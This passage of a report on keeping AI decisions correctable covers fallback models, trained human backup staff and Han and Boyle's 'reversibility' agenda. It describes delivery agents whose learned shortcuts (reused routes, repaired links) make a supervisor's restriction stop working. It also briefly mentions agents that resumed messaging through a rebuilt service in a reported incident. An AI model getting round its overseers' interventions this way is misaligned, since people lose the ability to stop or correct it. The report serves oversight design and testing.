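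Under the amended *Article 113*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in certain listed areas, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities have a separate rule. A lender that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it outside the Act's high-risk rules.

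### Different models and trained staff

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only if it gets those cases right. Suppose a lender has found 200 applications that its model decided wrongly. One fallback model is 97% accurate overall but repeats 150 of the errors, while another is 95% accurate and repeats only 30. The more accurate fallback is better during an outage, when it has to handle every kind of case, but the other is better for giving refused applicants a second opinion.

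A model from a different company may still make the same errors, as the matching models from Google and Writer showed. A lender can get more direct evidence by running both models on its own past errors. It should also check whether both models depend on the same data supplier, cloud provider or login system.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that even a different model may rely on the same incomplete record. A human reviewer who sees only a summary written by the system under review has the same problem. The paper examined 63 public sources about AI agents, mostly research papers. It found that 40 clearly described the tools agents could use, but only four described a clearly independent checker and only two a clear way to recover from a mistake. The systems may have had safeguards that the sources did not mention, and only one person classified the sources. Still, a buyer who relied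 on such documents often could not tell whether a checker was independent.

Using different models also creates work. Suppose two models make yes-or-no decisions on 10,000 cases and each is wrong on 5% of them. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 950 cases and are both wrong on 25. Someone has to resolve the 950 disagreements, but doing so gives them a chance to correct nearly all the errors. If the models make exactly the same errors, they never disagree and are both wrong on 500 cases. A firm whose two models agree on almost everything may therefore have less to review only because the models share their errors.

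Trained staff can provide a fallback that does not depend on any model. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 shows why they need practice. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. They did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the pilots had too little training to handle such a situation without automation.

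One accident cannot show how much practice would be enough. The pilots also faced a rare emergency with very little time, so routine manual flying might not have prepared them for it. In a 1983 paper cited by the EDPS, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explains that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which may be the hardest part. Staff who take over only when the system fails therefore need to practise failures as well as ordinary cases.

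Regular practice at making office decisions by hand could be fairly cheap. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and has ten assessors, who can each decide 20 a day without AI. If each assessor decides five a day by hand, people handle 5% of the claims in normal times. When the model fails, the assessors can handle 200 a day, or a fifth of the claims. They would have to start with decisions that will soon become impossible to correct, such as approval for urgent surgery, and leave claims for broken phones until later.

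This protection can survive a shared fault if each insurer has its own assessors, but not if all the insurers plan to call the same agency for temporary staff. These calculations don't measure how quickly real assessors lose their skills or how much practice they need to keep them. The insurer would have to find out by testing its assessors on cases with known answers.

### Keeping the power to intervene

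A safeguard that works when it is installed may stop working as the system changes. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes how this could happen in a delivery network run by several AI agents. One group of agents plans routes, another checks them, a third sends out the vehicles, and a fourth repairs communication links. At first, every delivery needs a newly planned route, so a supervisor can close a region, for example during a flood, by withholding the routes into it while other deliveries continue.

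The agents then learn to work faster. The checkers keep approved routes for others to reuse, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. Deliveries improve and nobody breaks a rule. But the next time the supervisor withholds new routes into a region, a checker passes an old route through a repaired link, and the vehicles go there anyway. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer stops the deliveries.

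Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed the problem, because the network was delivering more and following its rules. The supervisor would have discovered it only by trying to close a region. Han and Boyle therefore propose testing the restriction itself whenever a change to the system might affect it, such as when agents gain a new way to communicate or delegate work.

They call a system reversible at a given moment if the supervisor has at least one permitted intervention, J, that satisfies both

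Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Risk here is the worst-case chance of the forbidden result, allowing for the ways agents might adapt. Service is the useful work that continues. Someone has to choose the limits ε and u. In this example with invented numbers, the risk must be no more than 1% and at least 90% of other deliveries must continue.

| Intervention | Chance of a delivery to the closed region | Other deliveries that continue | Meets both limits |
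|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withhold routes, after they learn | 40% | 95% | No |
| Check authorisation before each vehicle leaves, after they learn | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |
| Shut down the whole network | 0% | 0% | No |

The check on departing vehicles works because agents can keep old routes but cannot use them without current permission for the region. Han and Boyle argue that the supervisor should install and test this check while the old restriction still works, and retire that restriction only once the check has taken over. The check fails if agents find any way to send a vehicle without going through it.

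Their meaning of "reversible" is narrower in one way than effective reversibility, because it covers only the power to stop a system from repeating an action. They accept that the physical results of earlier actions may remain. For example, closing the region today does not bring back a truck that drove into the flood yesterday.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It proposes copying a group of agents, letting each copy learn in a different way, and then giving every copy the same restriction. Researchers would measure how often the forbidden result occurred and how much useful work continued. Until someone runs this experiment, the delivery network example shows how a restriction could fail, but not how likely that is. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did something similar when they resumed exchanging messages through a rebuilt service, although OpenAI had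 not rebuilt it to stop them.

Han and Boyle also suggest giving the power to stop a system and the power to restart it to different people. A supervisor with limited evidence could immediately impose a narrow restriction, but someone else would need better evidence to approve the restart. A mistaken halt would therefore last longer, which could be harmful if hospitals or banks depended on the system. They leave open how to apply any of this when agents belong to several organisations and nobody controls every copy, as with a shared model that many organisations have downloaded.
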